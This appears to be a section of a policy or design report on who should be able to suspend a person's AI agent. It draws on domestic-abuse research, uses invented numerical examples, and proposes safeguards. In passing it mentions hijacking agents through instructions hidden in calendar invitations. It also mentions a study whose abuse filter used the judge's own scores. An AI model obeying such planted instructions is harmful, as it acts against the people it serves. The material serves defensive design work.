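| Honest | 950 | 0.2 | 190 | 24% |

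Hostile holders are 5% of the total but make 76% of the suspensions. The chance that a holder is hostile depends heavily on how many suspensions that person has already made, so a platform would be wrong to rely on either figure alone. With only the first, it might assume that nearly every suspension was honest, and with only the second, it might distrust everybody who used the power.

If honest suspensions occur independently and at random, about 172 of the 950 honest holders will make at least one in a given year, about 17 will make at least two, and about one will make three, while each of the 50 hostile holders will make 12.

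| Suspension in the year | By hostile holders | By honest holders | Share that is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person's first | 50 | 172 | 23% |
| A person's second | 50 | 17 | 75% |
| A person's third | 50 | 1 | 98% |

A reviewer should presume good faith the first time someone places a hold, even though most holds on the platform are hostile. By that person's third hold, the reviewer should no longer do so. Each hold may look plausible on its own, with a reason such as "large payment to a new account", so a reviewer who never sees the earlier ones could approve them all.

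The concentration in this example is realistic. A Google representative told the Copyright Office that during one week in June 2018, when one fraudulent sender automated its submissions, more than half of the copyright notices Google received were fraudulent. In Urban and colleagues' data, a single sender made almost 78% of nearly 74,000 requests aimed at file-sharing services that had already closed. The Copyright Office points out that the study counted each request separately, so it is unclear whether a few senders also made most of the 31% of requests that raised questions.

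Grouping cases can also change how serious they look. Egging one taxi in Denver seems minor, but 30 incidents by the same man amount to a campaign. In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism after four documented incidents involving Waymos, although those incidents allegedly involved damage as well as repetition.

The platform should group suspensions by principal as well as by holder. Five people who each stop the same agent once may be acting together, or the agent may be faulty. Timing is also worth checking, because suspensions that always begin an hour before an auction closes are suspicious even if there are only a few.

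A high count of suspensions should prompt a review rather than an automatic penalty, because honest suspensions don't really occur at random. Someone whose father receives false invoices every month may have good reason to order twelve holds a year. A hostile holder of the power who learns that the third hold brings scrutiny may stop at two. That would still cut hostile suspensions in the example from 600 to 100, but the remaining 100 would be harder to find among the 190 honest ones.

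Counting misuse by person helps little when many people each misuse an emergency stop once. The published figures on British train alarms don't show whether the same passengers were repeatedly responsible, but pulling the alarm after sleeping through a station doesn't suggest deliberate, repeated misuse. In such cases, as with the hospital exceptions, the reasons people give are more useful than their names.

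## Abuse of suspension powers in homes and close relationships

An abusive suspension within a family may not be recognizable from the holder's name or the stated reason. Suppose the three payments of $4,000 really are the deposit on a flat, and the principal is moving there to get away from the partner. The partner sees the alerts from the joint account, calls the bank and says, believing it, that there is no flat. The bank holds the fourth payment until the principal can explain it in the morning. By then the landlord may have let the flat to somebody else, and if the partner hears the explanation, they will learn that the principal plans to leave.

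The partner may only be worried about the money, but the call could also be part of coercive control. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes coercive control as an ongoing pattern rather than a single act. A reviewer may therefore find nothing wrong with any one suspension. Abusers often describe what they do as care or concern, according to eSafety's *Coercive control*, and some are relatives looking after an elderly person.

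### Why ordinary security fails at home

Security designers usually plan for attacks by strangers. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) cites a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security, which together covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 types of threat but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers. Levy and Schneier use the term "intimate threats" for privacy violations by partners, relatives, friends and carers. These attackers typically share a home with the victim, know a lot about them, have some power over them, and act from emotional motives that can include love.

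Many identity checks fail against someone who lives with the principal. A partner can tell a bank the principal's previous address or mother's maiden name, and can often pick up the phone that receives the login code. Levy and Schneier mention a woman who unlocked her husband's phone by placing his hand on the fingerprint reader while he slept. If the principal uses an AI agent, anyone who can unlock the principal's phone may be able to change the list of contacts and reply to the platform's notice. A reviewer could then believe they had heard from both sides when they had dealt with only one person.

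Deterrence works less well against emotional motives because it assumes that a holder weighs the likely penalty against the gain. Schneier recalls trying the combinations of a padlock at home as a child until it opened. Having to try up to 10,000 combinations might have put off a burglar, but he was bored and had all day. A jealous partner may likewise put in effort that no thief would think worthwhile. Bellini makes a related point about defences against fraud and phishing, which mostly assume an attacker who wants money and can therefore miss one who wants control. For example, they may not flag a partner who stops a payment but takes nothing.

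Abusers often have power over a partner's technology because they own it. Freed, Palmer and colleagues, in *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), quote a survivor whose husband had bought her phone and registered it in his name. She asked the phone company to change this, and it refused because the phone was his. The problem could be worse with an AI agent. If the abuser pays for the subscription, the platform's records may show the abuser as the principal. The platform would then treat a shutdown as a customer turning off their own product, so the person who relies on the agent would get no notice and there would be nothing to review.

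A partner with power over the principal can also force them to consent. Freed and colleagues report threats such as "give me your password or get out of my house". If the principal gives the partner a suspension power under such a threat, a platform that later checks whether the principal agreed will find that they did.

Appealing a suspension can also be dangerous. Levy and Schneier describe a "blank slate" problem, in which removing an abuser's access without a plausible excuse shows that the victim no longer trusts the abuser, and may provoke something worse. Victims' advocates sometimes advise leaving the access in place for that reason. An appeal is just as visible to the abuser, so a frightened principal may let the suspension stand.

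### Abusers who use the ordinary controls

Freed and colleagues held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors of partner abuse in New York City. They also interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors, including case workers, social workers, lawyers and police officers. They identified 27 types of attack from about 1,000 pages of transcripts. Most of the attacks needed very little technical skill.

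| What came up | Mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Harassment through social media | 49 |
| Tracking through ordinary location services | 47 |
| Victims sharing passwords while the relationship was good | 28 |
| Abusers controlling the victim's accounts | 27 |
| Abusers getting into accounts remotely, often by guessing | 26 |
| Abusers buying and paying for the victim's device | 20 |
| Suspected spyware | 15 |
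| Confirmed spyware | 3 |

Freed and colleagues call the typical attacker a "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface). This person logs in as an authorised user would and does only what the normal menus and buttons allow. A button for pausing an agent would be one of those controls, so an abuser could use it as designed, without having to break or bypass it.

The counts show how often a subject came up, not the share of abusers who do each thing. The professionals drew on hundreds of clients. All 39 survivors were women, and all but one reported no longer living with the abuser. The study includes almost no one still in an abusive relationship, though these people would be the most exposed to a suspension.

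Several of the stories still describe something close to a suspension. One survivor described a day when her abuser took the house phone, her mobile and the iPad, leaving her unable to call the police. At least eight victims had a device destroyed. Some abusers changed the password on a victim's account and set up two-factor authentication so that recovery codes went to the abuser's phone. Nine survivors said an abuser had found and deleted evidence they had collected. One had kept a journal on her phone, and her abuser took the phone, saying it needed an update.

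### Who controls a shared home

Control over a smart home tends to go to whoever sets it up. In a 2019 study of 18 participants, Geeng and Roesner found that smart homes reproduced the household's existing power relations, such as those between parents and children, and that "smart home drivers" had access to more functions than anyone else, according to the summary in *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022). *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) reports that these drivers were usually men and that the others in the home relied on them to manage changes. Levy and Schneier add that drivers often did not consult other members of the household because the drivers did not see them as "equal decision-makers in the home".

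Geeng and Roesner found tension over smart home devices at four stages: when people chose and installed them, in ordinary use, when things went wrong, and over the long term. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020) reports that they traced much of this tension to differences in power, agency, technical skill and interest. An emergency suspension belongs to the third stage, when things have gone wrong and the person who chose and installed the devices already has a prominent role.

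Eighteen people are too few to show how common the pattern is, but other researchers have described it too. *We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) calls the two groups "pilot" and "passenger" users and says that the pilots often end up with more control. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, notes that whoever installs a device generally sets the terms of its use.

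Some of this control is harmless, because someone has to set up household devices such as the thermostat. But the same person will probably also set up the household's agent, choose the emergency contacts, and decide what keeps running in reduced mode. Other members of the household may not find out what those choices were until the agent stops.

Remote control of cars is the nearest documented parallel to stopping someone else's agent. KUOW's *Domestic abusers are weaponizing apps and in home devices* describes an Australian woman whose former boyfriend stalked her for months through apps linked to her Land Rover. He could allegedly control the windows and stop the car remotely. Levy and Schneier describe what appears to be the same case and say he had the car's registration details because he had helped her buy it. eSafety warns that connected-car apps can lock the doors, sound the horn,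 and start or stop the engine.

### How common technology-based control is

A representative survey of more than 4,500 people, cited by eSafety, found that 51% of Australian adults had experienced some form of technology-facilitated abuse. Of those who had, 37% said it happened in a current or former intimate relationship, or about 19% of all adults. The category is broad, and the survey was published in 2023, before many households could have had an AI agent.

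Most online abuse comes from strangers. In an Australian Institute of Criminology survey reported by Roy Morgan, 15% of incidents of online abuse and harassment involved a partner, former partner or family member. The share was higher for controlling and restricting behaviour (25.3%), the category closest to suspending someone's agent, and for stalking and harassment (32.6%). These figures may understate the problem at home because, as eSafety points out, safety surveys tend to ask about single incidents and so miss patterns that build up over years.

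In a study of women who had experienced coercive control, 42% said that their partner had abused or threatened them online, or had used technology to control or stalk them. Among practitioners in family, domestic and sexual violence services, 98% had worked with clients who had experienced technology-based coercive control. The 98% figure doesn't measure how often practitioners see such clients, because someone who has seen one in ten years counts the same as someone who sees them daily.

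A platform would also have to account for what couples consider normal. eSafety's *Track, harass, repeat* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,046 Australian adults that the Social Research Centre conducted in October 2024. Almost a quarter of respondents thought it reasonable to expect to have a partner's device codes, and more than one in ten thought the same about tracking a partner through location-sharing apps. Among young adults, almost one in five thought this about tracking, according to Times News Group's *eSafety Commissioner sounds warning on coercive control* (2025).

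These answers measure attitudes, and many of the people who gave them will never abuse anyone. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told Cyber Daily and other outlets that couples can have practical and safe reasons for sharing passcodes or locations, and that she was concerned about people who come to expect it. Shared passcodes will probably give many partners the means to suspend each other's agents, even if the platform does not list them as contacts.

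### What a power over an agent adds

Research on AI and abuse within relationships has only just begun. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls, nine of which relied on data from 2023 or earlier. The shortage of published cases is therefore weak evidence that abuse is rare.

*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) studied AI agents as a tool for abusers. It used 110 prompts, half from users trying to manipulate somebody and half from users who might be the target, to test an agent running on a local model with simulated tools. A filter built for relationship abuse raised the refusal rate by 33.6 percentage points compared with a general safety instruction. With the filter, the judging model rated no responses as harmful help, partly because the filter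 used the judge's own scores to decide what to block.

Abuse involving phones, accounts and cars is a better guide to how somebody might misuse the power to suspend an agent. The table's middle column is documented, and its right-hand column is inferred.

| Purpose | Documented with existing technology | With a power over an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting off help | Taking phones; restricting bank cards and transport apps | One order stops payments, journeys and messages together |
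| Finding a pretext | Presenting restrictions as care | A formal emergency procedure to invoke |
| Learning secrets | Reading messages and call records | A review that makes the principal explain their plans |
| Acting as the victim | Messages to friends and employers in the victim's name | An agent that already has the victim's accounts and history |
| Threatening | Threats to cut off a phone | A stop that costs nothing to order or lift |

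#### Cutting off several things at once

An abusive partner could suspend a victim's agent while at work, and the victim might not find out until a taxi doesn't come. To take the victim's phone, the abuser would have to be in the room, and the victim would know immediately. The harm also grows with the agent's usefulness. Someone whose agent has paid the bills for two years may not remember which account the rent comes from, or have the password.

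If the principal has arranged to leave while the partner is out, a three-hour suspension could be enough to stop them. eSafety warns that the risks of coercive control can increase rapidly during and after a separation. This is also when a principal is most likely to be making large, unusual payments to strangers.

#### A claimed emergency

In the earlier example, a call from the partner raised the chance of fraud from 1% to about 38%, because the partner would rarely call about a genuine payment. A call is weaker evidence of fraud if some partners call whenever they see money going somewhere they don't control. Suppose one partner in twenty is controlling and calls on 60% of the nights with a large payment to a new account, whether or not there is a fraud. The others behave as before. Over 1,000 such nights, the bank would receive about 45 calls.

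| Calls (invented figures) | Number | If the bank stops the payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About a real fraud | 6 | Saves $20,000 each, or $120,000 |
| Needless, from a controlling partner | 30 | Costs $5,000 each, or about $150,000 |
| Needless, from any other partner | 9 | Costs $500 each, or about $5,000 |

In this example, controlling partners are 5% of all partners but make about two-thirds of the calls. A call still raises the chance of fraud to about 13%, far above the 2.4% threshold, so a bank that counted only late fees would stop the payments every time. Those stops would cost more than they saved, even using the earlier figure of $5,000 for losing the flat, which is low for the loss of a safe place to go.

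A controlling partner may also fake the evidence of an emergency. eSafety's warning signs include abusers creating a false browsing history on a victim's device and then blaming the victim for it, or changing the settings of smart devices to make the victim doubt their own mind. An agent's odd behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of a fault when the person reporting it has had access to the agent.

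#### What a review gives away

A partner who suspends someone's agent could lose the review that follows and still learn everything they wanted from the evidence. In a fair review, the principal has to explain what the agent was doing. If the agent was paying a landlord, the obvious proof is the tenancy agreement, which shows the new address. The agent's log may also contain a message to a divorce lawyer, a search for schools in another town, or an appointment with a doctor.

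Keeping the documents from the holder would not fully solve this. If the partner has told the bank that there is no flat, and the bank then releases the payments, the partner can work out that there is one. The reviewer would have to hide the outcome too, which is difficult when the money visibly leaves a joint account.

#### Acting in the victim's name

Abusers already impersonate their victims. One participant told Freed and colleagues that her abuser contacted potential employers pretending to be her and sabotaged the meetings she had arranged. Other abusers sent messages from victims' Facebook accounts to isolate the victims by damaging their friendships.

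An override could make impersonation more convincing. An agent that has written to the principal's sister for a year can refer to their past conversations and sign off as the principal does. If a holder told it to cancel a visit, the sister would have no reason to doubt the message. The principal might be unable to prove that the holder was responsible unless the platform recorded the holder's instructions separately from the principal's own.

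#### The threat alone

A case worker told Freed and colleagues that a partner who pays for a phone can make the other person obey by threatening to cut it off. In the worker's example, the victim couldn't afford another phone and had a sick grandmother who knew only that number.

Carrying out a threat against an agent would have few consequences for the abuser. A smashed phone has to be replaced and can be shown to the police, but a ten-minute suspension leaves only one line in a log, perhaps with a sensible reason beside it. Once the abuser has shown that the threat is real, they may never need to suspend the agent again, so a platform that flags abuse only after a third suspension would miss it.

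### Partners

Neither adult in a couple has general authority over the other, so a partner's right to suspend the principal's agent has to come from the principal's consent or from the partner's own stake in what the agent is doing. A joint account gives the partner a good claim to hold payments from that account, but not to stop the principal's messages or payments from the principal's own savings.

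Consent is a weak basis for giving a partner suspension power, because people often consent early in the relationship. Freed and colleagues repeatedly heard of victims who had shared passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was good. Couples could easily come to treat suspension power the same way, and see withdrawing it as a sign of distrust. A principal who refuses to name their partner as an emergency contact may have to explain why.

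Legal authority is not a sufficient test either. Levy and Schneier describe a Saudi government website where men could grant or refuse the women under their guardianship permission to travel, and could choose to get a text message if one of the women tried to board a plane. A platform that checked only for legal authority would have helped these men stop the women from travelling.

### Parents and teenagers

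Parents have authority over their children and a duty to use it. Pausing a 12-year-old's agent after it has spent $300 on a game is ordinary parenting. It is harder to decide where that authority ends. A 17-year-old's agent, for example, may be handling a job application, a conversation with a counsellor, and messages about a relationship the parents dislike.

In a 2016 Pew survey that Levy and Schneier cite, 48% of parents had looked through their teenager's phone records or messages, and 16% had tracked their teenager by mobile phone. Parents also face pressure to supervise. US authorities have charged mothers with endangerment for letting children play unattended in a park, so a parent who can pause a child's AI agent and doesn't may fear blame if something goes wrong.

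Teenagers have little recourse when supervision turns into control. Levy and Schneier note that the law offers almost no remedy for intrusions that fall short of abuse, often because it assumes that the carer's wishes match the child's interests. But most participants in *Strangers in the Room* (2020), who discussed imagined households with smart devices, agreed that parents could use them to control teenagers too much. The eSafety commissioner has also warned that tracking apps may teach children to accept constant monitoring. That is plausible, but a survey of adults' attitudes can't show it.

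After a separation, a parent can use their power over a child's agent to control the other parent. Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which an abuser gave a device to a shared child and gained access to the survivor's home through it. The survivor might not be allowed to take the device away, because the abuser had a legal right to contact the child. eSafety describes abusers who tell a child to call them regularly from the other parent's home but forbid the child to call the other parent from theirs. A parent could do the same by pausing the child's agent on their own custody days so that it couldn't send messages. Both parents might have equal authority over the agent, and the platform couldn't tell from the pause order alone whether the parent was enforcing a bedtime or isolating the child.

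Children can also abuse these powers against their parents. They are often the most skilled users of technology in a family and look after everyone's devices. Levy and Schneier point out that some have a motive to misuse that position, for example to take money from a parent's account. A teenager who has set up the household's agent might well know how to suspend the part that reports purchases.

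### Carers of older and disabled people

Needing care doesn't by itself reduce a person's authority over their own affairs. A man who can't use his hands may rely on an agent to write, make payments and open the door, and still be fully able to decide what it should do. His carer has no more right to suspend it than a neighbour would. The agent is also his accessibility aid, and a long suspension could have much the same effect as taking away a wheelchair. eSafety lists removing or damaging accessibility aids as a form of isolation.

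The position is different when a relative holds a power of attorney for someone who can no longer make certain decisions, for example because of dementia. Even then, the relative can end up approving their own request. Levy and Schneier explain that when a nursing-home resident can't consent to a camera, the decision usually passes to a representative, who is most often the relative who wants the camera. Similarly, a daughter might order the suspension of her father's agent, receive the notice on his behalf, and decide not to object.

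Conflict can arise even when relatives mean well. In one study, adult children consistently viewed sensors, cameras and location tracking more favourably than their elderly mothers did, and typically thought they could persuade their mothers to agree. A son who pauses his mother's agent because he thinks she gives too much to charity may sincerely believe he is protecting her, even if she wants to give the money away.

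Some relatives have worse motives. Levy and Schneier cite an estimate that about 10% of older adults suffer physical, sexual or psychological abuse, neglect or financial exploitation. They note that family members commit most of it, although relatives often justify monitoring as protection against care workers. A platform that trusted family members and distrusted paid staff would therefore favor the group responsible for most of the abuse.

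A paid home carer may spend more time with the agent than any relative does and may know the passcode for practical reasons, but has no authority over the client's money or messages. The agent may also record when the carer arrives and whether the client has had their medicine. A neglectful carer would then have a reason to suspend it, and could easily justify doing so by claiming that the client was confused. Honest carers also have an interest in these records, since the family may be using them to monitor the carers' work.

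### When a relative should be able to stop an agent

The potential for abuse doesn't make relatives' powers a bad idea. Levy and Schneier observe that many people would regard some unauthorised access in close relationships as warranted or even as a duty. A relative may also be the only person who can tell that something is wrong.

Scams are the simplest case. A bank may see nothing unusual in a widower's payments to a woman he met online, but his daughter knows that the woman has cancelled four visits, each time citing a new emergency that cost money. If he has told his agent to send whatever the woman asks for, the money could be gone before his daughter can persuade him to stop. A hold on payments to the woman would protect most of his savings without interfering with the rest of his life.

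Relatives may also notice a hijacked agent before the company does. eSafety reports that researchers have taken control of smart-home devices by hiding instructions in calendar invitations, which later turned off the lights and opened the blinds. The company's systems might record these as routine commands, but someone in the room would know that nobody had asked for them. A relative who received a strange message from the agent might also know that the principal would never write it. There is little objection to a short suspension in these cases, because the intruder has no right to the agent and the principal would almost certainly want it stopped.

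A manic episode is a much harder case. A person in one may spend recklessly with complete confidence, and an agent can do in an hour what once took a week of phone calls. No fault detector will trigger, because the agent is working as intended, but a sister who has seen two earlier episodes may recognise the third from a few messages.

The principal will probably object to a suspension, but the objection doesn't show whether the suspension is justified. A person in a manic episode may insist that they are well, and so will a healthy person whose sister is lying about their health. eSafety describes abusers who spread claims that a victim is emotionally unstable and persuade others that the victim is the one with the problem. Requiring several relatives to agree to a suspension would offer little protection once the family believed the abuser.

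A principal who has lived through such episodes can decide in advance, while well, who may pause which payments and on what signs. Without such an instruction, a relative's account of the principal's mental state seems enough to justify delaying a large, irreversible payment for a few hours so that a doctor or another independent person can speak to the principal. It does not seem enough to justify taking over the agent or cutting the principal off from their friends.

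The people who most need the power to suspend an agent may be victims of abuse whose abusers use one to harass them. Survivors told Freed and colleagues of receiving more than 200 text messages and 160 calls in a day. Some abusers switched to fake accounts or untraceable numbers in response to an order of protection. An agent could presumably continue the harassment while the abuser slept, and word every message differently. Victims can block the accounts they know about, but they have no contract with the company that runs the agent and may not know which company it is.

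A victim harassed by an abuser's agent has a strong claim to standing, but only over the agent's contact with them, because the agent may also be paying the abuser's rent or looking after the abuser's elderly parent. The victim should also decide when the stop takes effect. If a platform detected the harassment and cut it off without asking the victim, the abuser might blame them and turn up at their door.

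Restricting the stop to contact with the person who requests it also makes it of little use to an abuser. An abuser who falsely claimed to be the victim would only stop the victim's agent from writing to the abuser. The main exception is a separated couple with a child, because the stop could block a message that the child is in hospital.

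## Safeguards for shared homes and close relationships

When a relative or partner orders an agent to stop, the platform usually can't tell whether a daughter is protecting her father's savings or a partner is keeping the principal from leaving. Safeguards therefore have to limit what the order can do and give the principal a safe way to object.

### Separate permissions to stop, see and steer

Stopping an agent, seeing what it has done and giving it new instructions should be separate permissions. A relative seldom needs more than the permission to stop it. The daughter, for example, only needs to stop payments to one person.

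The password manager Bitwarden shows how easily permission to view can also give someone the power to act. Its users can give emergency contacts either "view" or "takeover" access. According to Bitwarden's *Add & Manage Trusted Emergency Contacts*, a contact with view access can read everything in the user's vault, including passwords, and so could log in to the user's bank. A contact with takeover access sets a new master password, which also removes any two-step login. According to Bitwarden's *Request & Grant Emergency Access*, the user must then get the new password before they can remove that contact. An abuser would refuse to hand it over, so no permission over an agent should let a relative lock the principal out.

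If the platform hides the details of the agent's activity, a daughter who sees only "payment to a new account" can't tell whether the money is going to a scammer or a plumber. The platform could show her the amount but not the payee's name. This protects the principal less when the money comes from a joint account, since the payee's name will be on the bank statement anyway.

*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes, recommends giving household members clearer permissions of their own and showing them who can access what. eSafety notes that many smart devices have no easily accessible list of the people who can use their functions or data. An agent should have such a list, but it should show names only after a separate login. Otherwise, a partner who opens the list on the principal's phone might find that the principal has named a new friend as a contact.

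Parental controls on AI assistants already separate these permissions to some extent. When OpenAI launched them for ChatGPT in September 2025, parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager couldn't use the service, and switch off features such as memory and voice. They couldn't read the conversations, although the company could alert them to signs of serious danger. A teenager could unlink the accounts, but the parent would receive a notice. The notice reassures a worried parent, but it also prevents a teenager with a controlling parent from leaving unnoticed. Blocked hours would do more harm with an agent, because they could interrupt it in the middle of a task such as a job application.

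### Functions nobody else may suspend

The agent should keep handling emergency calls, access to a little money, medication, and contact with support services, no matter who orders the stop. In an ordinary reduced mode, the principal chooses which functions stay on, but the platform would fix these for everybody so that a partner couldn't pressure the principal into removing them.

A protected allowance of $200 a day would cover a taxi, food and perhaps a cheap room for the night. It would also let a scammer take up to $1,400 a week. A daughter who places a hold could exclude the scammer's account from the allowance, but the scammer might open another.

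Medication needs more care. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) points out that security analyses of medical devices, like those of smart homes, often overlook a partner at home as a threat. Some deep brain stimulators come with controllers for changing the settings at home, and an insulin pump may be programmed through a phone app. Giving a carer access makes clinical sense when the patient is a young child or an adult without mental capacity, but it also gives an abuser a way to interfere.

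An agent that reminds the principal's father to take his tablets should keep doing so during a suspension. But if the agent is faulty, it may be telling him to take the wrong dose. A simple program that follows a schedule from his pharmacist would be safer than leaving the reminders to the agent.

Contact with support services has to stay both possible and private. *Supporting Survivors of Domestic and Sexual Violence* (2023), a set of rules from the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, requires phone companies to leave calls and texts to listed hotlines out of the logs that customers see. The companies keep a separate internal record. An agent platform could do the same, but the list would not include the principal's sister or a divorce lawyer, whom a frightened person might contact first. Protected functions also do not help a principal whose partner has taken the phone.

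### A reviewer who hears the principal in private

An outside reviewer can correct a wrongful hold only if the principal can speak freely. When setting up the agent, the principal could give the platform a safe phone number, perhaps at work, and a phrase that means "I can't talk now". The reviewer would ask yes-or-no questions and would not demand documents showing a new address.

The reviewer should give the relative the same message, "case closed", whatever the outcome. The relative could still see a payment leave a joint account. Letting every hold run its full length would at least conceal when the principal spoke to the reviewer, but it would delay every genuine payment.

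Private calls are expensive. The platform in the earlier example has 55,000 holds a day. If it made a half-hour call about one in twenty of them, it would need about 170 full-time reviewers. An AI reviewer would cost less but might be biased. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) examines whether chatbots are slower to refuse requests involving violence between intimates than between strangers, and argues that they treat the two cases unevenly. A reviewer with this bias could dismiss abuse as an ordinary family quarrel.

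Even a trained person will get some cases wrong, because the abuser may be listening to the call or may have told the principal what to say.

### Consent that expires

A relative's power over an agent should lapse unless the principal renews it, for example every three months. The platform would ask the principal through a private channel and treat no reply as a refusal. The principal then doesn't have to refuse anyone directly, and can say they forgot if a partner asks.

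Someone who deliberately lets a partner's emergency power lapse can claim to have forgotten to renew it, but this excuse works only if other people really do forget. Suppose that 100 people have given their partner the power, that 5 of them let it lapse because they want to withdraw it, and that 20% of the other 95 forget to renew it. The power lapses in 24 cases, and 19 of those (79%) are accidental, so a partner can't infer much from a lapse. But the same renewal rule that protects those 5 people leaves 19 others without a contact they wanted. Reminders would reduce that number, but would also make the excuse less believable.

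*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* criticises simple consent models for assuming a single user who makes informed choices, when people in a home have different amounts of power. Repeatedly asking the principal to renew consent has the same weakness if a partner is standing beside them and watching.

### Removing a holder without alerting them

Apple's Safety Check helps iPhone users review and end other people's access. Apple's *Safety Check for an iPhone with iOS 16 or later* describes an Emergency Reset that stops sharing with all people and apps at once, and an option to remove people individually. A Quick Exit button closes the settings immediately, in case somebody walks in.

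Whether the other person gets a notification depends on the feature. According to Apple's personal safety guide, someone who stops sharing their location in the Find My app disappears from the other person's list without a notification, but the other person is notified if they start sharing again. A partner who checks the list every day will notice anyway, and BCSTH, a Canadian association of women's shelters, warns that this can increase the danger.

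Safety Check doesn't cover accounts with other companies, and some of its options may be unavailable if the phone has Screen Time restrictions, which parents often use to supervise children. Someone who leaves a shared Apple home may still be at risk, because the person who manages the home can keep using its cameras. Apple's support page gives no figures on how many people have used Safety Check or whether it made them safer.

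An agent platform has to decide what people see when they press the stop button after their permission to use it has been removed. "You no longer have permission" reveals the removal. A fake confirmation hides it, but an honest daughter trying to stop a scam would wrongly believe she had succeeded. A better message might be "This request could not be completed. Please call us", provided the platform also shows it for technical faults.

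The platform should also avoid sending the principal an instant alert about the attempt, because the former holder may have the principal's phone in hand. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) describes a tool that detects partners snooping on a phone. For similar safety reasons, the tool avoids automatic blocking, real-time alerts and results visible to the phone's owner. Its developers had consulted five experts on privacy, security and partner abuse.

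### Laws on phone lines, cars and home devices

The US Safe Connections Act of 2022 lets survivors of abuse separate their phone line from a plan they share with an abuser. California has since passed laws on remote access to cars (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1394* (2024)) and to other connected devices (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025)). Each lets a person remove someone else's control without the account owner's approval.

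| | Phone lines | Cars | Other connected devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the person must show | Evidence of abuse | Legal possession of the car | Evidence of abuse and exclusive possession or control of the device |
| Deadline for the company | Two business days | Two business days | Two business days to end access or explain how to reset the device |
| What the other person learns | The company may notify the account owner | No data about the driver or any new account | The company must not notify the abuser |

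The device law requires exclusive possession of the device, which makes it much less useful to someone who still lives with the abuser, because the two may share possession of the thermostat. The law might cover an agent's control of the locks, but probably not an agent that only pays bills, since the request has to identify a connected device.

#### How the phone rules have worked

Under the FCC's rules, a phone company may not assess whether a survivor's evidence of abuse is true, although it can reject a line separation request that it reasonably believes is fraudulent. It must lock the account against other changes while it handles the request. It must also tell the survivor in advance when it will notify the account owner. AT&T's *Understanding the Safe Connections Act* (2024) says that the company alerts the owner when it separates the line and does not contact them earlier.

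*Disconnecting from Danger*, an investigation by the Utah broadcaster KSL, found that only one of six providers consistently gave correct information about the new rules. One survivor, Kristen Keener, lost a phone number she had used for more than ten years when her former husband removed her from his account. The provider's online form accepted only one megabyte of files, enough for one photo of her five-page protective order. After she contacted KSL and sent the company a Facebook message, she waited seven more days to get her own account.

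Verizon told KSL that it had handled more than 1,000 requests, so the law has helped some people. But it is hard to judge how well the process works without knowing how many survivors applied or gave up.

A principal needs a similar right to move an agent, along with its memory and settings, out of an account that a partner owns. Otherwise, a partner who cancels the subscription could take away two years of records and instructions. The platform would have to leave out the partner's messages and credentials, which may be difficult if both have used the same agent.

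#### Proof first or action first

California legislators disagreed over whether survivors should have to provide proof before a carmaker acts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *SB 1394* (2024) that two business days could be too long for someone in immediate danger who needed the car to escape. A rival bill would have required carmakers to cut off access immediately and allowed the paperwork to follow within seven days.

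EFF, a digital rights group that works with victims of abuse, opposed acting on a request before verifying it. It argued that an abuser could pose as the victim and use the process to cut the real victim off from the car, possibly for up to a week. The group accepted that immediate action would help a survivor who had no documents and needed to leave at once in the abuser's car, but thought the risks outweighed the benefits for most people.

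The final law requires proof before the carmaker removes someone's remote access, but it also requires a switch inside the car that immediately stops anyone outside from tracking it. The switch needs no password and sends no notification, and only a driver inside the car can turn tracking back on. EFF had objected to an instant switch too, because an abuser could use it while kidnapping someone. Still, requiring less proof for a narrower power makes sense for agents.

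The switch has been slow to arrive. According to *SB 719* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would move the deadline for new cars from January 2028 to the 2031 model year. Many existing cars would have until July 2027 instead of July 2026, unless the change was technologically infeasible. Carmakers said they begin developing a model nearly ten years before it reaches the road.

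Robert Herrell, who heads a consumer group, said the delay would "put women at risk of harm" (Davis Vanguard, 2026). The governor signed the bill on June 30 (Office of the Governor of California, 2026). The committee's version kept the web process for ending remote access. An agent platform can update its software faster than a carmaker can, but safeguards are still easier to build before millions of households depend on the product.

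### Who grants the power

The owner of an account shouldn't automatically have power over an agent that somebody else relies on. A husband who pays for his wife's agent has a good reason to control what he spends on it, but not whom she can write to. He could stop paying after a notice period that gives her time to move the agent to her own account.

Bitwarden users can grant a contact emergency access to their passwords and choose a waiting period of at least one day. If the user doesn't respond to the contact's request within that period, the contact gets access automatically. This helps a family when the user is unconscious, but a user could also fail to respond because an abuser has taken their phone.

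Bitwarden explains that rejecting an emergency access request doesn't remove the contact or prevent further requests. Suppose a user misses one request in fifty, and a hostile contact makes 60 separate requests. If the chances of missing each request are independent, the contact has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) of gaining access. One rejection should therefore block new requests from that contact until the user allows them again.

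A one-day wait is too long when an agent makes payments every ten minutes. The wait makes more sense for powers to view or steer the agent, while a named contact could have a narrow power to stop payments immediately.

Psychiatric advance directives let people prepare for a crisis in more detail. A person writes one while well, stating which treatments they would accept or refuse in a later mental health crisis, and may name somebody to make decisions for them. For an agent, a principal who has had manic episodes might write:

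> If I send more than $2,000 in a day to people I have never paid, my sister may hold such payments for three days, even if I object. She may not stop my messages.

This is better evidence of what the principal wants than a general permission they gave when opening the account. It also sets a trigger that the platform can check, since it can count payments but, unlike a doctor, has no sound way to assess someone's mental capacity.

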